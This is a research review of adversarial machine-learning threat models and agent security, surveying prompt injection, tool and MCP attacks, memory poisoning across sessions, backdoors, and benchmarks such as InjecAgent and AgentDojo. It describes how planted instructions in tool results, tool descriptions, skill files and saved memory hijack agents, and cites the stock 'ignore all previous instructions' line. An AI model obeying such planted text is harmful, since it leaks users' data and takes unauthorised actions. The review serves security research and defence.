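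In a forum post with the same title, Olsson wrote that experts usually understood this distinction, while journalists and policymakers often missed it. One reader was less sure about the experts, because many papers didn't explain what research problem they addressed or what real threat their authors had in mind. The reader wondered whether authors talked about real-world danger because they thought it would help them get published.

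### How real attackers behave

Gilmer and colleagues had argued mainly from examples. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence from deployed systems. Their team included researchers from Meta, two security companies and two universities. Their 2023 slides for the paper trace the project to a seminar the previous summer, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

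A search of a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning." Few reported incidents seemed to involve the attacks common in research papers, although companies have little reason to report such incidents even when they notice them.

They then went to a security company that runs a commercial detector for phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving away their passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to recognize logos, login forms and the general look of a page. It sends pages it cannot classify confidently to a human analyst. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 of them to analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the rest were unlike anything in the detector's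 training data.

The 100 pages relied on simple tricks. Of these, 25 showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurry logo, and 20 used cropping. Some left out the logo or the name. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that, without asking the attacker, they could not tell whether an image that looked like a lucky guess had been carefully calculated. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so a page that fooled it completely could have passed without anyone looking at it. The study shows that simple tricks are common and often effective, but it cannot rule out that some attackers use more sophisticated methods.

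A 2021 contest provided evidence about how many queries attackers need to evade phishing detectors. The organizers gave contestants ten phishing pages and asked them to alter the code so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. Contestants could test their pages as often as they liked, and ties went to whoever had sent the fewest queries. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

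A low query count can hide a lot of skilled work, although research papers often use it to measure how much effort an attack takes. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were a team of two and finished on day 42, the last day of the contest. The third-place contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners had considered an automated method that needs many queries. When they saw how few the leaders had used, they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. Criminals don't compete under these rules, so the contest is weak evidence of which method they would choose.

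Meta contributed a description of how Facebook fights spam. Facebook first checks whether a program is performing the action, then whether the account is fake or stolen, and then whether the user is behaving like a spammer. It examines the content of a post only after these checks, and the image classifiers studied in research papers belong to this last step. An attacker who sends thousands of test images is likely to fail the first check, and one whose post disappears usually cannot tell which check caught it. In the standard game, the attacker can go straight to the classifier, so the classifier has to be nearly perfect by itself.

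Combining several defenses doesn't guarantee security. In a 2020 malware contest, the winning defense combined several methods and stopped 77 percent of the submitted malware. The winning attackers still used a simple, already known technique to get all their samples past every detector, including the winning defense.

Apruzzese and colleagues compared these cases with the research literature by reviewing all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, meaning large neural networks, although many companies also use simpler methods. About 63 percent ran experiments on images, while 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only a fifth tested a system in real use.

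Three of the 88 papers gave the cost of an attack in money. One priced the projectors the attack required, and two priced the queries. None of the papers quantified the attacker's time and skill, which the phishing contest suggests can be a large part of the cost.

These figures cover more than the small-perturbation game, since only about half of the 88 papers were about fooling a trained model, and the review gives no count of how many of those used a norm. It does show that research as a whole concentrated on neural networks and images, the conditions that suited the small-perturbation game. Apruzzese and colleagues stressed that each paper was sound on its own, and the blind spots came from many researchers making similar choices.

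### What attackers can reach

Attackers also need access to a model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. They asked which parts of a system an outsider could see or alter, and compared the answers with what six well-studied kinds of attack require. The attacks included fooling a finished model, tampering with its training data, copying the model, and working out whether a particular person's data was used to train it.

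Each of the six was possible against some of the systems, but research tended to assume the attacker had too much access. Many attacks on classifiers assume that the attacker can submit inputs and examine the model's internal numbers, which makes it easy to calculate a gradient. Outsiders could do both for only 4.1 percent of participants' systems. Attacks in which the outsider submits inputs and sees only the results were possible for 34.6 percent.

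Even then, researchers often assumed an unusual number of queries. Eight of 11 published attacks of this second kind needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of participants set a limit in that range. About 16 percent allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit.

Research on poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, showed a similar mismatch. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 percent of the data. Grosse and colleagues used the share of data from public sources as a rough guide to how much an outsider could alter. Fewer than 11 percent of participants had a share in that range, and most used either very little public data or a great deal.

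Standard threat models also tend to leave out tampering with the code and models that developers reuse. Almost 90 percent of the survey's participants used open-source code to develop their models, and about half started from a model someone else had built. An attacker who tampered with either would not need to perturb anything. Few researchers had studied attacks through code libraries.

These percentages are probably somewhat low, because they include the participants, about a quarter of the total, who skipped at least one of the main questions about access. Participants also could report only the kinds of access they knew about, and a clever attacker might find others.

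Threat models can also fail in the opposite direction. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the same four conferences and found an inappropriate threat model at least partly present in more than half. These papers used machine learning as a security tool, for example to detect malware, and a threat model counted as inappropriate if the paper had not properly considered attacks on the machine-learning model itself. The result therefore shows that many people who built security tools worried too little about anyone trying to fool them, not that researchers worried too much about small perturbations.

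The reviewers chose the 30 papers to represent a range of security topics rather than sampling at random. Every paper had at least three of the ten problems the reviewers looked for.

These studies seem to give conflicting advice. Arp et al. recommend testing a system, where possible, against attackers who know everything about it. Apruzzese et al. and Grosse et al. want more work on attackers who know much less.

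An anonymous reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggested that researchers may reasonably assume an attacker is limited to queries if the system allows nothing else, but shouldn't rely on a defense that fails once the attacker learns how the defense works. This distinction removes much of the conflict. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted it, but still thought it unfair to reject a paper just because its attacker has limited knowledge, if that attacker is likely.

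### The case for the simplified game

Researchers learned from small perturbations that a classifier can be very accurate on ordinary images and still make absurd mistakes on images that look the same. Restricting attacks to small perturbations made these mistakes easy to reproduce and measure. In a footnote to the 2018 critique, Goodfellow defended such work as basic research that might later matter for security, as long as it revealed something fundamental about neural networks.

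The same argument came up in public in July 2022, after an employee of the security company Sophos explained why adversarial examples were not a priority there. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce the exchange. Konstantin Berlin, who led the company's AI team, asked why it should put this threat first when its detectors already missed so many attacks that were more common. For criminals, he said, the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognizable pattern. Battista Biggio, a researcher who had studied attacks on machine learning for years, replied that his group wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others, and that "ML is not learning what we expect it should learn". He said they had never expected to beat a complete commercial product.

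Both could be right, since Berlin was deciding how to spend a company's budget and Biggio was explaining what researchers had learned.

Grosse and colleagues' survey also supports the researchers, because all six kinds of attack were possible somewhere. Criminals rarely seem to use gradients, but that may only be because they don't need to yet. If defenders learn to catch blurry logos and misspelled names, more elaborate methods could become worth the effort, much as organized crime ignored cash machines for years before taking an interest in them.

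There is less evidence that the original toy problem achieved what researchers hoped it would. Gilmer and colleagues found that the best defenses had essentially been trained for the test itself, and that their success did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. The toy problem helped researchers discover a weakness and compare attempts to fix it, but a better score was not good evidence that a product had become safer.

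Some researchers who had worked on small perturbations wanted to move on. In *Attacks that matter*, a 2021 talk, Carlini told colleagues that they were now "really good at generating adversarial examples" and should attack real systems with realistic threat models. Someone trying to get past a content filter could make only a limited number of queries and would not know how the filter processes images. He noted that the usual limits on the size of a change don't matter for malware.

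By 2025 many researchers had turned from image classifiers to language models, and the small-perturbation problem was still largely unsolved. It is also hard to tell whether real attackers compute gradients, the question in Apruzzese and colleagues' title, because a successful attack rarely leaves evidence of how the attacker found it. They ended their 2023 slides with that question and the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)," and called for forensic methods that could tell a calculated input from a guess.

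## How far has agent security research converged on prompt injection?

Prompt injection is the most common subject in agent security research, but by the most recent count, about three in five sources describe no prompt injection attack. The focus is stronger in the benchmarks researchers build and in the attacker they assume. How strong it looks also depends on which attacks a study counts as prompt injection.

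### Counting sources and attacks

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 research papers, security advisories and incident reports that appeared up to July 2026. They were chosen from 186 candidates, found with seven groups of search terms and by following citations. The review includes only sources that report an attack meant to change what an agent does, in enough technical detail to show how the attack works, and leaves out ordinary model errors.

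Two coders split the sources into distinct attacks. They counted an attack as new if it used a different mechanism, but not if it only had a new goal, a different target model or a reworded prompt. The final list has 284 attacks, each in one class according to what makes it work. A source can appear in several classes.

| Class of attack | Sources (of 98) | Distinct attacks (of 284) |
|---|---|---|
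| Prompt injection | 38 (38.8%) | 57 (20.1%) |
| Tools and the Model Context Protocol | 21 (21.4%) | 70 (24.6%) |
| Memory and retrieved documents | 21 (21.4%) | 34 (12.0%) |
| Skills and supply chains | 17 (17.3%) | 51 (18.0%) |
| Backdoors that a trigger activates | 14 (14.3%) | 19 (6.7%) |
| Several agents working together | 12 (12.2%) | 18 (6.3%) |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 10 (10.2%) | 24 (8.5%) |
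| Goals and planning | 4 (4.1%) | 11 (3.9%) |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Skills are reusable packages of instructions, often with code, that people install to teach an agent a task.

Prompt injection has the most sources, but the tool category has the most distinct attacks, partly because of the coding rules. The same malicious instruction in a web page, an email or a document can count as one attack, because in each case the model fails to separate instructions from data. The 38 prompt injection sources therefore averaged only 1.5 distinct attacks each, while the 21 tool sources averaged more than three. The share of sources is the better guide to where researchers put their effort.

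The search terms also affected the mix of candidates, so a team using other terms would have found different shares. Of the 186 candidates, 50 came from the search for skills and supply chains, and 22 came from the search that named indirect prompt injection and tools.

The coders often disagreed about which attacks to list. One listed 280 and the other 251, and only 164 were on both lists. They chose the same class for 79 percent of the 159 shared attacks that could be compared. They later resolved their differences by checking the sources, but the gap of 13 attacks between the top two classes is still too small to rely on heavily.

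Truong-Le and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures how often criminals use an attack or how much harm it does. An attack counts once whether someone saw it in the wild, demonstrated it in a laboratory or only described it in theory.

The same review lists 452 safeguards, of which 247 (54.6 percent) try to keep malicious content or tools out and 141 try to detect them. Only 48 limit the damage of a successful attack, 14 repair what it changed, and two (0.4 percent) help with recovery, for example by revoking access or notifying people affected. The coders agreed on the type of safeguard only 69 percent of the time, so the smallest numbers are uncertain, but no plausible recoding would close the gap between safeguards that prevent or detect attacks and those that deal with the consequences. This gap matters most for attacks that leave something behind, such as a false entry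 in an agent's memory, because deleting the original message does not remove the entry.

The sources link safeguards to attacks in 660 cases, but in 382 of them nobody had tested the safeguard against that attack. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection strong in 32 of the 278 tested cases.

### What counts as prompt injection

An MCP server gives the agent a description of each tool, which the model reads when it decides which tool to use. If an attacker hides an instruction in that description and the model obeys it, the attack is prompt injection by the usual definition. Truong-Le and colleagues count it as a tool attack because they consider the manipulated tool interface decisive.

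Other researchers use the term "prompt injection" differently. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses malicious tool descriptions as a form of prompt injection and extends the term to instructions that an agent saves and acts on later. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) includes a skill file with a hidden instruction among its real-world examples of prompt injection.

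| Where the malicious instruction sits | Class under the rules of Truong-Le and colleagues | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's description | Tool attack | Prompt injection (Xie and colleagues) |
| The agent's saved memory | Memory poisoning, if the attack depends on the saved entry | Stored prompt injection (Xie and colleagues) |
| A skill file | Skill or supply-chain attack | Prompt injection from a trusted source (Chang and colleagues) |

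These choices can reverse the ranking. In 33 of the 284 attacks, the attacker plants something in a tool's description or technical specification, and it takes effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. If all 33 were counted as prompt injection, that class would grow from 57 attacks to 90, or 32 percent of the total, and would be larger than the tool attack class. Counting every tool attack as prompt injection would raise the share to 45 percent. Both recounts probably overstate prompt injection, since a misleading description can make an agent prefer a tool without containing any instructions.

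There are practical reasons for both definitions. A researcher trying to make models ignore planted instructions may not care whether the instructions arrive in an email or a tool description. The distinction matters to a company deciding what to inspect, because it can review a tool before installing it but cannot review every future email.

It may be impossible to tell from the text alone whether something is an attack. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that tells its reader to send a report to a certain address. The agent should send the report if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but not if the user asked for a summary.

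### The attacker that most studies assume

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examines where attacks enter an agent and what access the attacker needs. The revised version covers 274 papers, 86 of them on threats to agents. It gives papers more than one label where necessary and excludes a paper from any comparison for which it has too little detail.

They classed 50.5 percent of attacks as specific to agents, meaning they have no counterpart in a standalone language model. Another 41.4 percent carry over from the model, either unchanged or made more effective by the agent around it, and the remaining 8.1 percent were hard to classify. The comparison is with standalone language models, so the split doesn't measure how many attacks were already known from conventional software.

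Injection attacks and jailbreaks, the two most studied threats, differ in how often they are specific to agents. Of 36 labels for injection attacks, 23 were agent-specific, often because the instruction arrived through a tool that a standalone model would not have. Of 25 labels for jailbreaks, which try to get a model past its safety training, 20 carried over from standalone models. Some jailbreaks became much more effective against agents. In one study in the survey, GPT-4o's rate of harmful behavior rose from 12 percent in a chat window to 74 percent when it controlled a browser.

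Of the 74 papers that described how the attack reached the agent, 56.8 percent used the conversation, meaning the user's request or the developer's instructions. Tool responses appeared in 24 papers, web pages and other parts of the agent's environment in 20, and retrieved documents in 17. Only five used messages between agents, and none used an agent's review of its own work. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that convenience explains much of this pattern, since a researcher can attack a conversation without setting up tools, long-term memory or a second agent.

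Of the 77 papers that stated the attacker's access to the model, 51.9 percent allowed only queries and 27.3 percent required no access. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the literature has "a single dominant threat model". In that threat model, an outsider with no special privileges uses channels the agent already reads to try to make it leak data or act without authorization. This attacker resembles the malicious sender who can only email the user's assistant. Agreement on that attacker is stronger evidence of convergence than the number of papers with "prompt injection" in the title.

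Assumptions have also changed within prompt injection research. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 papers, including 37 on attacks, collected through Google Scholar searches for "prompt injection attacks" and "LLM agent attacks" that ended on October 20, 2025. The review excludes work on jailbreaking agents, and because it set out to collect prompt injection papers, it cannot show how much of agent security research they make up.

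Of the 37 attack papers, 20 studied indirect injection and 17 direct injection. In 28, the attacker had no access to the model's internals. The attacks in 30 papers aimed to make the system take a wrong action or produce a wrong output, those in four aimed to steal information, and those in two aimed to disrupt the system's reasoning so that it became slow or unusable. Wang and colleagues describe a gradual move from attacks on standalone models, often with access to their internals, to attacks on agents without that access. The totals don't show when or how quickly this happened. Critics of research on small image perturbations had asked for attackers with this kind of limited access, and prompt injection researchers seem to have adopted them fairly early.

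Fourteen of the 37 papers used automated methods to search for effective injections, but Wang and colleagues found that defenses and benchmarks still relied mainly on handwritten ones. Benchmarks also tended to leave out tasks in which an agent has to act on what it reads, such as following a configuration file. A defense that ignores outside content can therefore score well on such a benchmark but fail at ordinary tasks.

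### Attacks that last beyond one session

For *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) searched four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026 and narrowed 1,634 records to 116 papers. Chu classified each paper by layer of the agent system and by time scale. The seven layers are the model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem of suppliers, and governance. Three of the four time scales cover attacks that take effect within a single call to the model, within a session, or across sessions. The fourth covers behavior that training put into the model or that emerges without a distinct attack.

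The grid has 144 entries because some papers belong in more than one cell. Only nine entries, or 6.3 percent, fall in the six of 28 cells that cover the top three layers and the last two time scales. There is no reason to expect an even spread, since some combinations of layer and time scale may describe threats that are rare or hard to define. Chu believes these six cells contain the most severe threats, which a count of papers cannot establish.

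Chu coded all the papers alone. When the right cell was unclear, Chu chose the lower layer and the faster time scale, which moved papers out of the area that turned out to be nearly empty. Older papers outside the leading venues needed at least 20 citations, but 26 recent papers were included without them because they covered thinly studied areas, which worked in the opposite direction. The share stayed below 9 percent when Chu varied the coding. The search left out most vendor advisories and industry talks, which may contain some of the missing work.

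The grid cannot show how far prompt injection outweighs tool attacks, because Chu puts prompt injection in the tool layer.

Chu also reported that no benchmark in the survey tested either of the last two time scales. This claim doesn't quite fit the survey's description of BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of hidden behavior in models, which Chu counts under the fourth time scale. Shahriar and colleagues found a similar gap for attacks across sessions. Among 25 papers that measured weaknesses in agents, 14 tested tool responses, one tested long-term memory, and none tested messages between agents.

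Later work has partly filled the gap. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues released a benchmark of 486 attacks that cross from one session to another. In the first session, the agent receives malicious content and may save it in its memory, a file or an application. The researchers then delete the conversation but keep whatever the agent saved, and a user makes a harmless request in a new session.

On average, 41.9 percent of the attacks succeeded from start to finish across five models and three kinds of work (online shopping, travel and finance). Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6 percent of the time, attempts to change an action 35.5 percent, and attempts to change the agent's preferences 6.8 percent. Four widely used detectors caught between 0 and 14.8 percent of the attacks in the first session. The tests ran in a simulated environment and success varied a good deal between models,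 so the average does not estimate the risk to any particular product.

Chang and colleagues list two more benchmarks of attacks on long-term memory, Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo. Researchers can therefore now measure attacks across sessions, though still mostly with specialized benchmarks. Xie and colleagues also describe their subject as an expansion of prompt injection, so researchers can move into neglected areas while the number of papers on "prompt injection" keeps rising.

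### Many attacks, few techniques

A large number of prompt injection tests can cover only a small range of attacks. Chang and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the user can see the malicious instruction and whether it takes effect only under a certain condition. Most benchmarks concentrate on one type of attack, in which a visible, easy-to-read instruction arrives in one piece, takes effect unconditionally and does not change the agent's memory. One benchmark has 208,095 different attacks from a public contest, all built around four scenarios.

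The properties form 144 possible pairs, and 19 of them (13.2 percent) appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Of the 36 pairs that combine two less common properties, 15 are missing. The team picked the benchmarks for variety and did not try to include every one, so other benchmarks may include some of the missing pairs.

The missing combinations can succeed where existing benchmark attacks fail. Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo attacks that had all failed against GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, and rewrote each one so that it depended on a condition, stayed on the subject of the user's request, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. Seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for injection attacks on agents use a fixed set of attacks, although researchers have begun to aim explicitly for wider coverage.

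Repetition can also affect training. In red-teaming, developers attack their own system to find its weaknesses. Many now train a model to write injections, save the ones that work, and retrain the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bigger collection of successful attacks produces a safer agent.

Two published red-teaming tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were run against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 pairs of tasks. Each pair combined a user's task with an attacker's task. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 percent of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39 percent.

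The team then retrained each model on each tool's attacks in two ways. Supervised training had the model copy correct actions recorded without an attack. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. They tested every retrained model on 40 pairs from AgentDojo with three kinds of attack that were not in its training, and recorded the worst result.

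| Model and training | Attacks collected: RL-Hammer / PISmith | Tasks hijacked out of 40: RL-Hammer / PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 / 7,132 | 11 / 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 4,282 / 7,132 | 6 / 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 / 1,783 | 10 / 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 1,671 / 1,783 | 6 / 8 |

The larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons. In the first row, the agent trained on more attacks failed 47.5 percent of the time, while the other failed 27.5 percent of the time. But the other comparisons differed by only one or two tasks, and the two Llama-8B collections were almost the same size. The 40 test cases were also unusually hard, because the team chose ones where simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding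 the same prompt injection*. The experiment shows that training on more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defense, but it is too small to show that it usually makes the defense worse.

He and colleagues think the likely reason is repetition. A tool earns the same reward for reusing a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, as for finding a new one. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could satisfy such features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

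To compare attacks by technique rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and built a small dictionary of recurring techniques from them, so that a few entries together could approximate any one description. Another language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained a separate set of attacks. If a tool kept finding new techniques that those attacks also used, its score should have risen as it collected more successful attacks. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds.

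PIPETTE, the team's own system, adds a reward for new techniques:

reward = s × (1 − E)

Here s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E is the score for how well existing techniques explain it. A successful attack that merely rewords an old one gets almost no reward. With this reward, the dictionary scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. On the same 40 test cases, attackers who could keep revising their injections succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents at most 10 percent of the time. PIPETTE also changes how the agent is trained, so this low success rate doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The dictionary scores are more direct evidence of repetition, but they depend on a language model's judgment and a single family of comparison attacks.

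## Why did agent security settle on prompt injection?

In less than two years, prompt injection got a name, an influential threat model, first place on an official list of risks, and two benchmarks for agents. It is fairly easy to document how this focus began, because the people behind these steps often explained their reasons, but explaining why so many others followed takes more guesswork.

### A name borrowed from databases

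On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of a trick that worked on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. In one, Goodside asked the model to translate a sentence that told it to ignore the request and write something else, and the model did so. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed calling the trick "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

Willison, a software developer, saw a security flaw in the products companies were already building with GPT-3. These products joined the company's instructions to whatever a user typed and sent the model the result as a single piece of text. Web developers had created SQL injection vulnerabilities in the same way, and Willison hoped for a similar fix, in which OpenAI would offer separate inputs for instructions and data.

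A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate inputs, and injections still worked on it. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought the hoped-for fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models worked.

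Meanwhile, the public had found out how easy the attack was. On September 15 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten a president, using only a Twitter account. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) repeated the comparison to SQL injection a day later.

People compared prompt injection to SQL injection for years. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once said prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025 David C, writing for the same agency, called the comparison dangerous. Many colleagues with web security experience had misunderstood prompt injection because they assumed it was the same kind of problem as SQL injection, so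 they might expect the same kind of fix.

David C considers SQL injection a poor guide to fixing prompt injection, but thinks its history may still help predict the damage. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had defenses. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding generative AI to most of their applications, and David C fears a similar wave of attacks.

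### From a trick to a general threat

Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection in February 2023, as Microsoft and others were rushing to connect language models to search engines, email and office software. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot, code-completion tools and their own test applications.

They sorted the possible harms into categories adapted from conventional cybersecurity: stolen information, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. They classified harms instead of techniques so that their scheme would remain useful as techniques improved. They also thought that every known cybersecurity threat could conceivably be mapped onto the new systems. A researcher interested in fraud or computer worms could therefore study either one under the heading of prompt injection.

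Greshake and colleagues also argued that prompt injection takes less technical skill, money and knowledge of the model than other attacks on machine learning. They thought this gave criminals a practical reason to use it, and that machine-learning security researchers might have overlooked such attacks. Critics of research on small perturbations had made much the same complaint.

### Turning the threat into a benchmark

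In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first benchmark of indirect injection for agents with tools. They went through 330 simulated tools from an earlier project and kept the 17 that return text an outsider could change, such as product reviews, shared notes or emails. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 62 malicious instructions and one user request for each tool. Thirty of the instructions harm the user directly, for example by unlocking the front door, and 32 steal data. They paired every request with every instruction, which gives 17 × 62 = 1,054 tests.

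Each test begins after the agent has called the right tool. The tool's result contains a malicious instruction, and the test measures whether the agent obeys it. An agent based on GPT-4 obeyed 24 percent of the time. Adding a standard line that told it to ignore all previous instructions raised the rate to 47 percent. A version of GPT-4 specially trained to use tools obeyed only 7.1 percent of the time, even with the extra line.

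About 30 percent of the malicious instructions that GPT-4 wrote lacked a necessary detail, such as the currency for a sale. An agent would have had to ask for the missing detail, so the attack would have failed for a reason unrelated to security. Zhan and colleagues added these details by hand.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, wanted to test agents on whole tasks. They simulated an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, and wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. They then paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting:

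(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

In one of the bank cases, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The file contains a placeholder, which the researcher fills with an injection. The agent can make any number of tool calls before it ends its run. Ordinary code then checks the simulated bank to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent money to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model to judge the result, because a successful injection might fool the judge as well.

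| | What AgentDojo fixes | What researchers can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who controls some of the data that tools return | What the attacker knows, such as the user's name |
| Channel | Marked places in emails, files, web pages and similar content | The wording of the injection |
| Goal | One of 27 preset tasks | Nothing, unless they write new tasks |
| User | Honest, with a single request | Nothing, unless they write new tasks |
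| Agent | The tools available in each setting | The model, its instructions and its defenses |

Researchers still use AgentDojo widely. In May 2026, for example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* used it to compare 13 models from six providers. A later version of the benchmark has more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

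### What an AgentDojo score measures

AgentDojo's main security score is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = cases in which the attacker's goal is met ÷ all cases tested

Two other scores measure how often the agent completes the user's task, one without an attack and one during an attack. The second counts only cases in which the agent also does nothing harmful.

The attack success rate weights every case equally, so sending a harmless email for the attacker counts as much as giving away a security code. It also doesn't measure how likely any of these attacks is outside the benchmark.

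A low attack success rate can mean that the agent is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. One goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one or the other but never both, so the attacker scored zero. AgentDojo can also test whether an agent achieves the attacker's goal when given it as an ordinary request, which helps separate security from ability.

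A model's caution can also lower the attack success rate. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo, and none of the attacks they reported succeeded under the default instructions. But when they read the transcripts, they saw that the model often put off financial actions because the request left out details, so they added an instruction telling the agent it had enough information to act. Zhan and colleagues had tried to avoid the same problem by making their malicious instructions complete.

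The choice of attacker goals also affects which defenses look effective. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defense in which the agent decides which tools it needs before it reads any outside content, and loses access to the rest. It cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5 percent, largely because many user tasks only require reading data, while the attacker usually needs to send or change something. In 17 percent of cases, the user's task already requires every tool the attacker needs, so the defense can't help. It also wouldn't stop an injection in a hotel listing that persuades the agent to recommend that hotel.

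Some cases have simpler faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that in the unpaid-bill example, the injection overwrites the details the agent needs to pay the bill, so the agent fails the user's task even if it ignores the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at each new defense instead of reusing the same injections. They also showed how much wording matters. An injection that addressed the user by the wrong name succeeded 23.2 percent of the time, compared with 45.8 percent for one that used no name. Two years later, *AutoDojo* (2026) reported that evaluators still tested most defenses against fixed injections. A system that rewrote its injections, knowing only whether each attempt had worked, succeeded more often than fixed injections against many defenses that had looked strong. Its success rate rose sharply when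 the user left more decisions to the agent.

### How the official lists are made

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of its list for applications that use language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

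The first edition of OWASP's list came out in 2023. For the second, in November 2024, contributors brainstormed, voted and drew on practitioners' experience, according to project lead Steve Wilson in OWASP (2024). The team had also carried out a survey and interviews. In an article that malware.news reposted in May 2024, Wilson said that data privacy was participants' top concern. He also wanted the list to rely more on data, as OWASP's other lists do.

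The third edition, in August 2026, was the first to use a large collection of incidents. The team gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases of software vulnerabilities and AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Cyber Security News, the community vote counted for about 75 percent of the ranking and the incidents for 25 percent. Prompt injection ranked first because of the vote, and would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

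OWASP says public databases record fewer successful injections because companies work hard to prevent them. That may be true, but one could explain a shortage of incidents the same way for any risk that experts rank highly. Some injections may also go unrecognized in the databases, since a report of stolen data won't necessarily include how the theft began. The databases also include harm that involved no attacker. Misinformation, for example, was among the most common risks by number of incidents, and it often comes from a model's mistake. The incident count is therefore a poor measure of how often each kind of attack succeeds, but it doesn't support ranking injection first.

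The meaning of the top entry also changed in the 2026 edition. According to the security company Invicti (2026), it now includes injections that work across different media or persist in an agent's memory, as well as the damage a hijacked agent can do. "Excessive agency", the risk of giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. The security company ReversingLabs notes that this pushed supply-chain risks and data poisoning down to fourth and fifth.

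OWASP published a separate list for agents on December 9, 2025. It covers memory poisoning, privilege misuse, failures that spread through a system, and misplaced trust between agents, according to OWASP Hub's *OWASP GenAI Security*, an unofficial directory. Some of these problems can begin with an injection, but people who use the list can also start a threat model from other problems.

NIST's adversarial machine-learning taxonomy organizes attacks by type without ranking them. Its 2025 edition discusses agents but leaves out ordinary software bugs, which is sensible for a document about machine learning. However, a team that used the taxonomy as a complete checklist for an agent would miss those bugs.

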